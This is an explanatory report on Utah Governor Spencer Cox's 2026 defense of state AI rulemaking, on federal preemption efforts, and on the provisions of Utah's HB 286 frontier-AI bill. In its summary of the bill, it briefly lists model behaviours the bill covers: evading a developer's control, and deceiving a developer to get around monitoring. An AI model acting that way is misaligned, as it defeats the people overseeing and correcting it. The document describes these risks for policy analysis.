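# Governor Spencer Cox's Defense of State AI Policymaking Against White House Pressure

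## Who makes AI rules in the United States, and where Utah stood by early 2026

On 19 February 2026 Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, told a political summit in Washington, D.C., that regulating artificial intelligence is a job for the states. A week earlier President Donald Trump's White House had sent Utah a memo opposing HB 286, a state bill that would have put safety and reporting duties on large AI companies, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The episode drew notice because Cox and Trump belong to the same party. Republicans had been quarreling over the matter for most of a year, and Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) places Cox's remarks within that tension between respecting state AI laws and supporting Trump's push to speed up the industry.

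### State power, federal power and preemption

American states do not need federal permission to regulate. The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers, and the Tenth Amendment, reproduced in Justia's *Federal Police Power*, reserves the rest "to the States respectively, or to the people." The states' general power to govern, which lawyers call the police power, covers laws for public health, safety and welfare. For example, a state legislature can use this power to regulate a product sold to children.

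Congress can legislate only under a specific power granted by the Constitution. For business regulation this is usually the Commerce Clause, the power to regulate trade with foreign nations and "among the several States." Courts once read those words as excluding trade within a single state, but Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Source of National Police Power* describes the "virtual disappearance" of the line between trade inside a state and trade across its borders. Congress can clearly regulate a chatbot that a California company offers online to the whole country, and Utah can regulate it too when the user is in Utah.

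Federal law prevails over conflicting state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land." That clause is the basis for preemption, in which valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, describes two main types. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. It is implied when courts infer the same result from a federal law's structure and purpose. Courts may find that federal rules are so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate in the field, as with nuclear safety. Or they may find a conflict, either because a company cannot obey both sets of rules or because the state's rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

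In all of these cases, judges look for what Congress intended. They sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional police powers unless it made that purpose clear, though the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

Congress can override state rules by regulating companies, but it cannot order a state legislature not to legislate. The Supreme Court drew that distinction in *Murphy v. NCAA*, when it struck down a federal statute that forbade states to authorize sports gambling. Under that ruling, Congress can preempt state law only by directly regulating private actors, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* explains.

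When Congress has overridden state rules, it has usually replaced them with federal ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, traced this pattern through several older technologies. After states began considering their own limits on car exhaust in the 1960s, Congress authorized the executive branch to write national limits, then overrode the states' rules in 1967 and let only California seek a waiver. For food labels, Congress set strict national requirements and let states enforce them but not change them. Airlines come closest to what opponents of state AI laws have wanted. In 1978 Congress loosened federal economic regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating "rates, routes, or services," but a federal agency continued to regulate air safety.

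A president's order announces policy and instructs the executive branch, but it does not bind state legislatures as a federal statute can. According to Bullock's *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), the order Trump signed against state AI laws in December 2025 "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws," although it directs federal agencies to take steps that might make preemption easier later. Those agencies can sometimes override state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress, and Congress had delegated no power to preempt state AI rules, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025). A memo to a state legislature, like the one Utah received, has no legal force.

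### How a bill becomes law in Utah

Neither an order nor a memo could strike down a Utah statute, so the easiest time to stop one was before it passed. Opponents can do that at several points in Utah's legislative procedure. The legislature has 75 representatives and 29 senators, with Republican majorities in both chambers, and holds one regular 45-day session each year, starting in January, according to Ballotpedia's *Utah State Legislature*.

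A bill that starts in the House goes first to the Rules Committee, which assigns it to a standing committee. The sponsor presents the bill there at a public meeting, where members of the public can usually comment. The committee can amend the bill, replace it, hold it, table it, or send it to the full House with a favorable recommendation. Passage on the floor takes 38 votes in the House and 15 in the Senate (Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel, 2014). Those numbers are majorities of all the seats, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the bill. A bill that passes the House needs a Senate sponsor and then repeats the process there. If the two chambers cannot agree on amendments, a six-member conference committee tries to settle the text.

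The governor has a formal role only after both chambers pass a bill, though he may lobby for it earlier. He has 20 days from the end of the session to sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without his signature. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

Bills that reach the floor wait on a list called the Board, where legislators can "circle" them. *How a Bill Becomes a Law in Utah* (2017) describes a circled bill as dormant until changes or agreements allow its sponsor to have it uncircled for debate. The ACLU of Utah's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* gives the usual reasons as a wait for new wording or more votes. The motion is routine, and many circled bills come back. But the session is short, and a bill still circled when it ends fails without any member having to vote against it. HB 286 stopped at this stage after the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to circle it,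 Utah Public Radio (2026) reported.

### Cox and the AI laws Utah already had

Cox became governor in January 2021 and won a second term in November 2024. From July 2023 to July 2024 he chaired the National Governors Association (NGA), the bipartisan body of state and territorial governors, and as chair he founded Disagree Better, a campaign to get politicians and citizens to argue across party lines without contempt. He is also a long-time critic of social media companies, and under him Utah enacted a series of laws on children's use of social media, including the Utah Minor Protection in Social Media Act. Legislators were particularly worried about features designed to hold users' attention, such as infinite scrolling. The state's account of its AI policy, the Pro-Human AI Initiative's *About the Initiative*, presents this experience with social media as the reason for acting early on AI.

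Cox signed Utah's main AI statute, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, on 13 March 2024, according to the bill history in the Utah State Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). It passed unanimously. One part of the act creates liability for uses of AI that violate consumer protection law if the user of the technology has not properly disclosed them. The rest establishes the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) dates the office's launch to May 2024, though some press reports put it in 2023, before the act was signed. TownLift's *Utah launches ‘first-in-the-nation’ Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) reported a public launch event on 8 July, with Cox present.

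The office can ease rules as well as propose them. If existing state law, written without AI products in mind, hinders a company developing or deploying one, the company can ask for a regulatory mitigation agreement, which exempts it from particular requirements for a limited time. In return, the company accepts the office's oversight terms, including transparency and reports on outcomes. In *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cox and Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, gave the example of ElizaChat, a company using AI to support teenagers' mental health, which entered the program because health care and education are both heavily regulated. Zach Boyd, the office's director, described the arrangement to Government Technology as a way to "temporarily relax laws" while businesses experiment in ways the state is comfortable with.

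The act also set up a learning laboratory, a research program that studies a problem and recommends legislation. Its first subject was mental health, and it consulted hundreds of people in that field and in AI. Its report recommended legal protection for developers who follow best practices, guidance for clinicians, and limits on selling users' data and on targeted advertising. That work led to HB 452, the 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which requires disclosures to users and protects their personal information. It too passed unanimously, with support from developers, professional associations, libertarian groups and consumer advocates, according to Cox and Busse. They are not neutral about their own program, but *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*, an outside review from the Emerging Technology Observatory, also found that Utah had favored experiments and targeted consumer protections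 over broad duties on private companies.

These measures were temporary. In 2025 lawmakers extended the 2024 act only until 1 July 2027, according to a later update to *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework* (Werner, 2024). Utah's existing laws also did not regulate how AI models are built. HB 286 would have been new for the state because it placed duties on the companies that develop the largest models.

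### Two failed attempts in Congress

By the summer of 2025, even Utah's modest AI laws were at risk from Congress. In May the US House of Representatives passed Trump's budget package, the "big, beautiful bill," which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but no federal rules to replace it. Senators then rewrote the ban so that states wanting certain federal grants would have to pause enforcement of their AI laws. Deseret News put the grants at $500 million, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the wording applied the condition to the whole $42 billion federal program for extending broadband internet.

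Supporters of the ban feared that different AI rules in each state would slow American companies in their race with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised an end to "the chaos of 50 different state laws" in a post quoted in KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws*. Utah's Republicans mostly agreed that such differences could be a problem but opposed the ban as the solution. Rep. Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee who would later sponsor HB 286, wrote a protest letter dated 6 June to Utah's US senators, Mike Lee and John Curtis. At least 62 of the state's 104 legislators signed it, from both parties, including House Speaker Mike Schultz. FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* quotes the letter's warning that a blanket moratorium would "undermine state sovereignty" and halt progress where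 lawmakers were already working with industry. Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, had joined colleagues from other states in a similar letter to congressional leaders in May.

Sen. Kirk Cullimore, a leading Utah Republican who signed the letter and sponsored most of the state's AI legislation, was more open to compromise than the letter suggests. He told Deseret News that the ban was meant to stop "foundational regulations," laws restricting the kind of technology that companies can develop. Utah had no such laws, and Cullimore objected that the ban was worded so broadly that it covered everything else. He thought a condition limited to foundational regulation would be appropriate. He was defending Utah's right to regulate AI products but was ready to give up some of its power over the underlying models.

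Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the provision from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the provision, but she abandoned that deal and offered the amendment with Cantwell's support, Axios (2025) reported. By then, seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side. Senators were less united than the tally suggests, because Cruz voted to strip the language once the deal was gone but still wanted preemption.

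The idea returned within months, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way in November to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. State lawmakers from 43 states sent Congress a letter opposing it. *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, MacKenzie's announcement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts the number of signers at more than 290, but its party breakdown (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent) adds up to 280. Republicans made up more than a third on either count. On 2 December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure but said he and his colleagues were still looking at other places (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*,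 2025).

The final text of the defense bill, released that Sunday, omitted the moratorium. The next morning Trump posted that he would issue an executive order, writing, "There must be only One Rulebook" (StateScoop, *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*). He signed the order on 11 December. Utah's AI laws were still in force when its legislature convened in January, and by the end of the month a House committee had given HB 286 a favorable recommendation.

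## What Cox said in Washington on 19 February 2026

On the morning of Thursday, 19 February, Jonathan Martin, Politico's politics bureau chief, interviewed Cox at the Grand Hyatt hotel in Washington as part of the outlet's annual Governors Summit. Politico (2026) advertised the summit as "held alongside" the NGA's winter meeting. At the time, HB 286 had sat in the Utah House without a vote since the start of February.

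Besides AI, Martin asked Cox about immigration, religion and his own plans, according to Deseret News (2026), and Cox said he was not running for president in 2028 or for the Senate. He said he was grateful for a relationship with Trump in which "I can push back," but he agreed with Martin that the president was not trying to unify the country and added that Trump would say the same. *Gov. Spencer J. Cox's Schedule* (2026), which the Utah Governor's Office issued a few days earlier, listed a Republican Governors Association breakfast with Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, shortly before the interview and a discussion with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shortly after it.

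### The governors' meeting and the dispute over invitations

Governors were also in a dispute with the White House that week over invitations. Presidents customarily invite all governors to a business meeting and a dinner during the NGA's winter gathering. Trump first planned to have only Republicans at the meeting, then announced that he had invited everyone except two Democrats, NGA vice chair Wes Moore of Maryland and Jared Polis of Colorado. He said they were not "worthy of being there," Deseret News (2026) reported from an event the evening before Cox's interview. The NGA's Republican chair, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, refused to let the association take part in a meeting that excluded members, and the NGA canceled its White House session. As many as 18 governors said they would skip the dinner. Cox's schedule still listed both White House events, though on Wednesday he did not say whether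 he would go to the dinner.

On Wednesday, 18 February, Cox appeared with Stitt and Moore at a forum on civil disagreement, moderated by Steve Inskeep of NPR. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) hosted it with Disagree Better, Cox's former campaign, now an independent nonprofit. Much of the discussion was about loneliness, community service and the loss of local institutions. When it turned to the Constitution, Cox said the founders had expected leaders at the top to "try to act like kings," whatever their party, and had divided power for that reason. He said governors therefore "have to continue to push back on the federal government," which he called too powerful.

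Cox blamed Congress as well as presidents. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for Civil Discourse and State-Led Solutions* (2026) summarizes his argument that Congress had given up its authority and the presidency had taken it. *Governors arrive in Washington eager to push past Trump's partisan grip* (Cappelletti and Sloan, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him on the growth of executive power under recent administrations. "Presidents aren't supposed to do this stuff," he said, and it was "up to the states to hold the line." None of this was about AI, at least in the published accounts, but it shows that Cox had aired a general complaint about Washington, covering presidents of both parties, the night before his Politico interview.

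In the published accounts, Cox spoke about AI in Washington that week only on the Politico stage. The caption on an Associated Press photograph that KUER ran with its story places him on Thursday at "an event at the National Governors Association Winter Meeting," but his schedule had no NGA session before Friday. At Friday's opening session, he joined Stitt, Governor Matt Meyer of Delaware and the pollster Frank Luntz to respond to Luntz's figures on national division. The National Governors Association's *Division, Trust, and the Road Forward* (2026) describes the group discussing partisan primaries, public service and leadership, and includes no comment from Cox on AI. He was not on the panel for the meeting's energy session, which the association's *Red Tape and Rising Demand* (2026) lists as the governors of Alaska, North Dakota, West Virginia and the US Virgin Islands. Both summaries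 are short and could have left out a passing remark.

### The remarks on AI, claim by claim

KUER reports Cox's broadest claim, that "regulation should be left to the states," but does not quote the full sentence. Taken alone, those words would leave Congress no role. Nextgov does not use the phrase and reports a narrower position, that Cox supports Trump's effort to unleash American AI but wants states to have authority over "certain safety issues." The narrower position fits better with the example Cox chose, which all three of the main news reports quote.

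According to Deseret News, Cox led into that example by saying he was worried about new technologies and "what they're doing to our kids." It was "one thing," he said, for a company to develop a model while the country was "fighting China," but "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state," he had a problem with it and was going to get involved. He conceded that developing models to compete with China was a different matter, but he did not specify how far that concession went or say that states have no power over how companies build their models.

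Not all the reporters kept to those limits. Nextgov reported in its opening sentence that Cox supported states regulating aspects of AI "development and deployment," meaning both building a model and using it in products. But its quotations from him support state regulation only of deployment, and it later paraphrases him as wanting states to have a role in putting AI systems to use across various sectors. The difference matters a good deal for a bill like HB 286, which is aimed at the companies that develop the largest models.

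Cox then said that the Supreme Court would back him. KUER and Nextgov both quote the prediction, while Deseret News ends its quotation just before it. Neither KUER nor Nextgov quotes him naming a case or giving a legal reason. In Nextgov's version, he expects the Court to back him up "on that," which can only refer to his getting involved when companies sell sexualized chatbots to children. His prediction, at least in these words, does not cover every AI law a state might pass. A statute requiring developers to publish safety plans would raise other questions, so readers can infer little about it from his confidence about the chatbots.

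Cox was friendlier to the industry on data centers. He told Martin that states should support them, but that this "doesn't mean we should be handing out favors." He said the companies had more money than any in history and could pay for the buildings themselves. Nextgov, the only one of the three outlets to report these remarks, adds that he cited changes to Utah's energy laws that allow new power production for very large users. He said the changes keep ordinary customers from paying the higher electricity prices that AI's demand can cause.

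Other governors had the same worry. *Trump is all in on data centers. Governors, not so much* (Aton, 2026) describes governors of both parties competing for data centers at the NGA meeting while fretting about electricity prices. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum denied that the centers were pushing prices up. But Cox's position on who should pay for the electricity was close to Trump's. Five days after the interview, Trump said in the State of the Union address that technology companies had an obligation "to provide for their own power needs," according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter, *White House AI Policy Update* (2026).

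Cox also denied that politicians have to choose between welcoming AI and regulating it. "Let's use this technology to benefit humankind," he said, and regulate it so that "they don't destroy humankind." He called this common sense and said most Americans agreed, though Nextgov quotes no survey or other evidence from him. The remark is vaguer than the one about chatbots, because "they" could mean the companies or their machines, and he did not say which level of government should prevent such destruction. But it is the only quotation from that morning in which he went beyond harm to children and raised the possibility of catastrophe. A state that took it literally would have to look at the most powerful models as well as the apps sold to teenagers.

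Cox's sharpest word was "preposterous," but accounts differ on what he applied it to. Deseret News reports that he was describing the Trump administration's telling states what to do on gambling and AI. Bianco (2026), in Politico's afternoon newsletter, reports that he called it preposterous for the federal government to be "coming in and trying to tell us" to back off from state measures on AI and data center expansion. That version of the remark does not include gambling. Both writers quote only fragments within their own sentences, so his exact wording is uncertain. They agree that he was objecting at least partly to federal instruction on AI. He may well have been objecting to federal instruction on gambling too, since he also discussed sports betting in the interview and had been fighting with a federal regulator about it since Tuesday.

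### The fight over prediction markets

The regulator was Mike Selig, Trump's chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The commission oversees derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the future price of wheat or oil. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out based on events such as an election result or a basketball player's performance. Several states regard at least the sports contracts as unlicensed betting and have gone to court over them.

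In a video posted on Tuesday, 17 February, Selig announced that the CFTC had filed a brief in support of the markets and of its own "exclusive jurisdiction" over them. Mediaite's *Republican Gov Hits Back At Trump Official Trying to Limit States’ Rights* quotes his argument that the commission had regulated such markets for more than two decades. He also said that they let ordinary people insure themselves against things like a jump in energy prices, and that they served as a check on the news media. He told anyone who challenged the commission's authority, "we will see you in court."

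Cox answered on social media the same day, as the news story *Utah governor blasts Trump admin on prediction markets* confirms. He said he did not remember the CFTC having authority over a "derivative market" in LeBron James's rebounds. He called the markets "gambling—pure and simple," said they were ruining families and young men in particular, and said they had "no place in Utah." He promised to use "every resource within my disposal as governor of the sovereign state of Utah" to beat Selig in court. Chris Christie, the former Republican governor of New Jersey, attacked Selig's position in similar terms.

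The post helps explain Cox's AI remarks because it is more explicit about where he thinks federal power stops. He argued that a bet on a basketball game is gambling, whatever the platform calls it, and therefore lies outside the commission's authority. He did not claim that Utah could ignore federal law on derivatives. His argument about AI is similar. He allowed that developing models might serve a national purpose, but singled out a product he thought a state could obviously police. Both times he started from harm to young people in Utah and expected the courts to side with him.

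The federal government had a stronger legal case on prediction markets than on AI. Selig led an agency that already regulated derivatives, and he could at least argue that its authority displaced state gambling law. The White House had no comparable agency for AI. If Cox was willing to go to court over prediction markets, he had little reason to accept that states must defer to Washington on AI. His two vows in one week make it hard to read the AI remarks as a favor to one bill or legislator, though they do not amount to a worked-out theory of federalism.

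### Whether Cox endorsed HB 286

Cox does not mention HB 286 in any of the interview quotes these outlets published. KUER connected his remarks to the bill in a story that opens with Cox pushing back on the administration's "meddling" in state policy, describes the memo against Fiefia's bill, and then gives his view that regulation belongs to the states, introduced with "For his part." A reader could easily conclude that Martin had asked about the bill and that Cox had defended it. Neither Nextgov nor the Deseret News mentions the bill in its report. Nextgov presented the remarks in the context of Congress's failed moratorium and the December 2025 executive order.

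KUER's framing is reasonable as context. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had made the memo public on Sunday, 15 February, and on Tuesday Cox was due to meet his staff about legislative priorities and then the leaders of both chambers. He very likely had the dispute in mind when he complained about federal officials telling states what to do. But his quoted words defend only his state's right to pass a law, and a governor can defend that right without wanting the particular law in dispute.

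Coverage from the rest of the month does not show whether Cox supported HB 286. Axios's story has no comment from him. On 25 February he welcomed the members of a state AI task force, saying the technology "must remain human-guided," in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026), but he was again arguing for Utah's leadership in general. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, wrote to him and to legislative leaders, pleading with them to advance the bill. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*, reported the letter on 26 February and described AI regulation as a big priority for Cox, but reported no endorsement of the bill. A day later, Mintz's review of the bill's prospects cited only his line about leaving regulation to the states, and took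 it as a view about state authority.

He may have held back because the bill had not passed either chamber, its text could still change, and committing early would have left him less room to bargain. He may also have had doubts about the bill, since it placed duties on model developers and his own example had treated model development more gently. It is unclear from his February remarks which explanation is right. The example he chose was closer to another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which dealt with companion chatbots designed to simulate a continuing emotional or social relationship with the user. Among other things, it would have barred them from producing content that promotes sexual behavior when talking with minors. Fiefia argued for it on the House floor in Salt Lake City on 20 February, the day after Cox spoke.

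## What HB 286 would have required of AI companies

HB 286 was also partly about children and chatbots, but it dealt with companies' safety plans and disclosures and did not ban any kind of conversation. KUER reported that the bill was inspired by the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide. Fiefia said Raine first used OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework help and then began talking to it about his mental health. His family alleges in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the chatbot validated his plans and offered to help write a note.

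The bill went well beyond that case, to AI-assisted weapons and models that escape their developers' control. *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, the announcement carried in Utah Policy, justifies the bill on the grounds that most AI companies had voluntarily committed to writing safety plans but Utah did not require them to. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, endorsed the bill in the same announcement. Its subheading claims the support of 90% of Utah voters, but the survey found 90% support for requiring AI developers to have safety and security protocols. Few people oppose safety protocols in the abstract, so the figure is weak evidence of what voters thought of this bill.

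The version that reached the House floor was a rewrite known as the first substitute. Hawkins (2026), who chaired the House committee that heard the bill, reported on 27 January that its members voted 8–0 to recommend replacing the original with the substitute. The House made the switch the next day. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, which comes from a bill-tracking service, lists no later text before the House circled the bill (put it on hold) on 5 February, and the Better Utah Institute also lists the substitute as the current version.

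### Which companies and chatbots it covered

Most of the duties in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) applied to "large frontier developers." A company could qualify as one only if it had trained, or started to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that takes at least 10^26 computing operations to train. A machine doing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that many. The count included later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Universities were exempt when they used such models only for academic research.

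To be covered, a company would also have needed at least $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue and revenue unrelated to AI. The bill would therefore have covered a small laboratory owned by a large corporation.

The child-safety duties would have applied only to large frontier developers that also operated a "covered chatbot," defined as a service that held humanlike conversations with ordinary people, was foreseeably likely to attract users under 18, and had at least one million monthly active users. The chatbot could run on a smaller model than the one that made the company a frontier developer. But a company that built a companion app on somebody else's model and had never trained a frontier model itself would have had no duties under the bill.

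### The harms it was meant to prevent

The bill defined two kinds of risk. A catastrophic risk was a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares did not count as property loss. The harm also had to come about in one of these ways:

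- the model helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Companies would not have had to count information already available in much the same form from sources other than AI models. The bill also excluded lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of a model and other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

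Because the loss had to come from a single incident, a chatbot that contributed to sixty separate suicides would not have posed a catastrophic risk under this definition. The bill needed another category for such cases. It defined a child safety risk as a material and foreseeable risk that a developer's chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The comparison with a human made it possible to apply a familiar legal standard without deciding whether software can intend anything. The definition did not mention sexual content, the subject of Cox's example in Washington. Such content would have counted only if it amounted to one of those harms.

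HB 286's definition of a child safety *risk* expressly included injury or death "as a result of self-harm," but its definition of a child safety *incident*, which triggered a report to the state, left those words out. A company could have argued that it had to plan for a suicide encouraged by its chatbot but didn't have to report one. That argument looks weak because the incident definition still covered causing a minor's death, but the omission is odd given the bill's origin.

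### What a large developer would have had to do

HB 286 would have required every large frontier developer to write a public safety plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish it on its website and follow it. The plan would have had to explain in detail how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does in response, and how it weighs the results before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It also had to cover the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) from theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company might get around the company's oversight. A company that made a material change to its plan would have had 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

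The bill set no minimum standard for any of this. A company could have complied by publishing a lax threshold for danger and meeting it. But the duty to follow its plan would have let the attorney general enforce promises that were previously voluntary. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, defends this design in California's similar law. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Such laws leave the choice of safety practices to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and make them disclose the evidence so that officials can check it and write better rules later. This is a reasonable response to the uncertainty, but it depends on officials being able to check the evidence.

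**Child protection plan.** A large developer with a covered chatbot would have had to publish and follow a second plan, on child safety risks. This plan would have covered many of the same topics as the first, including outside evaluation and incident response, but not danger thresholds or the security of model weights.

Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, the company would have had to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It would also have had to publish similar summaries on child safety before putting a new or substantially modified model into its covered chatbot. The state could not have rejected a summary or delayed a release. If a company found a serious risk and summarized it honestly, it could still have released the model as long as its own plan allowed that.

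HB 286 would have barred frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how they managed them. It would also have barred large ones from misleading the public about whether they were following their plans. The ban would have covered omissions, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

**Incident reports.** A large developer had 15 days from discovering a safety incident to report it to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Child safety incidents counted, and so did four kinds of "critical" incident:

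- theft, tampering or accidental release involving a frontier model's weights, or any unauthorized access to them;
- an actual catastrophe of the kind the bill defined;
- loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone or shows a materially increased catastrophic risk;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows the same increase in risk.

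HB 286 would have required companies to notify an appropriate police or public safety agency within 24 hours if a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That deadline would not have applied to child safety incidents. If a company discovered that its chatbot was encouraging a particular teenager toward suicide, the bill would have given it 15 days to file a report with the state's AI office and would not have required it to alert anyone sooner.

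At least every three months, or on another schedule the office agreed to, a large developer would have had to send the office a summary of its own assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The bill required no other regular reports on models that the public might never see. The office could have kept these reports and the incident reports out of public records, and could have shared them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Starting in November 2027, it would also have given a legislative committee an annual report with anonymized totals and suggested changes to the law.

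**Whistleblower protection.** HB 286 would have barred frontier developers of any size from punishing employees for certain reports or using contracts to prevent them. The protection covered reports of violations, or of specific and substantial threats to public safety or to a minor, made to the office or through the company's internal channel. Large developers would have had to provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to any employee who raised a concern. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement, double back pay and damages. Employees who knowingly or recklessly made false reports would have lost this protection, and if they sued, a court could have ordered them to pay the company's legal costs.

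### Redactions, federal rules and penalties

HB 286 would have let companies redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. Companies would have had to describe what kind of material they had removed and why, as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The bill gave the office no express power to demand that version, which would have made excessive redactions hard to challenge.

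If the federal government adopted reporting requirements that were at least as strict as the bill's or substantially equivalent, the office would have been allowed, but not required, to write rules giving companies another way to comply. Because this provision was in the section on reporting, it did not clearly apply to the published plans.

Only the attorney general could seek penalties, by suing on the office's behalf. The maximum was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026) projects $1 million a year in penalty revenue because the state's analysts assumed one first-time violation a year. It also estimates continuing annual costs of $105,000 for the Department of Commerce and $122,700 for the attorney general's office.

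### A worked example

Suppose a company had revenue of $2 billion, had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and ran a chatbot with five million monthly users, many of them teenagers. Under HB 286, it would have been a large frontier developer with a covered chatbot. It would have needed both plans on its website by 6 May 2026, when the law was to take effect. Before releasing a new frontier model in the chatbot, it would have had to publish two sets of summaries, one on catastrophic risk and one on child safety.

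Under HB 286, if a company's staff discovered on 1 September that an intruder had copied its model's weights, the company would have had until 16 September to report the theft to the office, even if nobody had been hurt. If the thief seemed about to use the model in an attack that could kill people, the company would also have had to alert the authorities within 24 hours.

If the company never published the child safety summaries, reported the theft a month late, and misled the public about following its safety plan, a court could count three violations. The largest possible penalty would then be $1 million plus two times $3 million, or $7 million, which is 0.35% of the company's annual revenue. The bill did not explain how to count violations, for example whether a document missing for a year is one violation or many, so the maximum could be higher.

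A developer with revenue of $300 million and a model identical to a large developer's would not have had to produce plans, summaries, incident reports or quarterly reports. The bill would still have barred it from lying about covered risks or punishing whistleblowers. But civil penalties applied only to large developers, so the company could not have been fined under the bill for false statements. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued.

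### How it compared with California's and New York's laws

Much of HB 286 matches the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, almost clause for clause. Governor Gavin Newsom had approved SB 53 four months earlier, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) brought New York's law closer to California's. It adopted the same $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

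The three texts use practically the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. They differ mainly on these points:

| | Utah's HB 286 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection plan | Required for covered chatbots | None | None |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
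| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who must report incidents | Large developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Whistleblower section | All employees of frontier developers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

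HB 286 was broader than California's SB 53 in some respects, most obviously on children, and less demanding of smaller developers. Its whistleblower section covered more people, though California's other labor laws protect employees whom SB 53 leaves out. A case would have been harder to win in Utah, where the employee would have had to prove that the company acted because of the report. In California, once the employee shows that retaliation was a contributing factor, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

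Unlike HB 286, New York's law requires large developers to file disclosure statements with the state and share the cost of overseeing them. It also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, whereas HB 286 had no such geographic limit.

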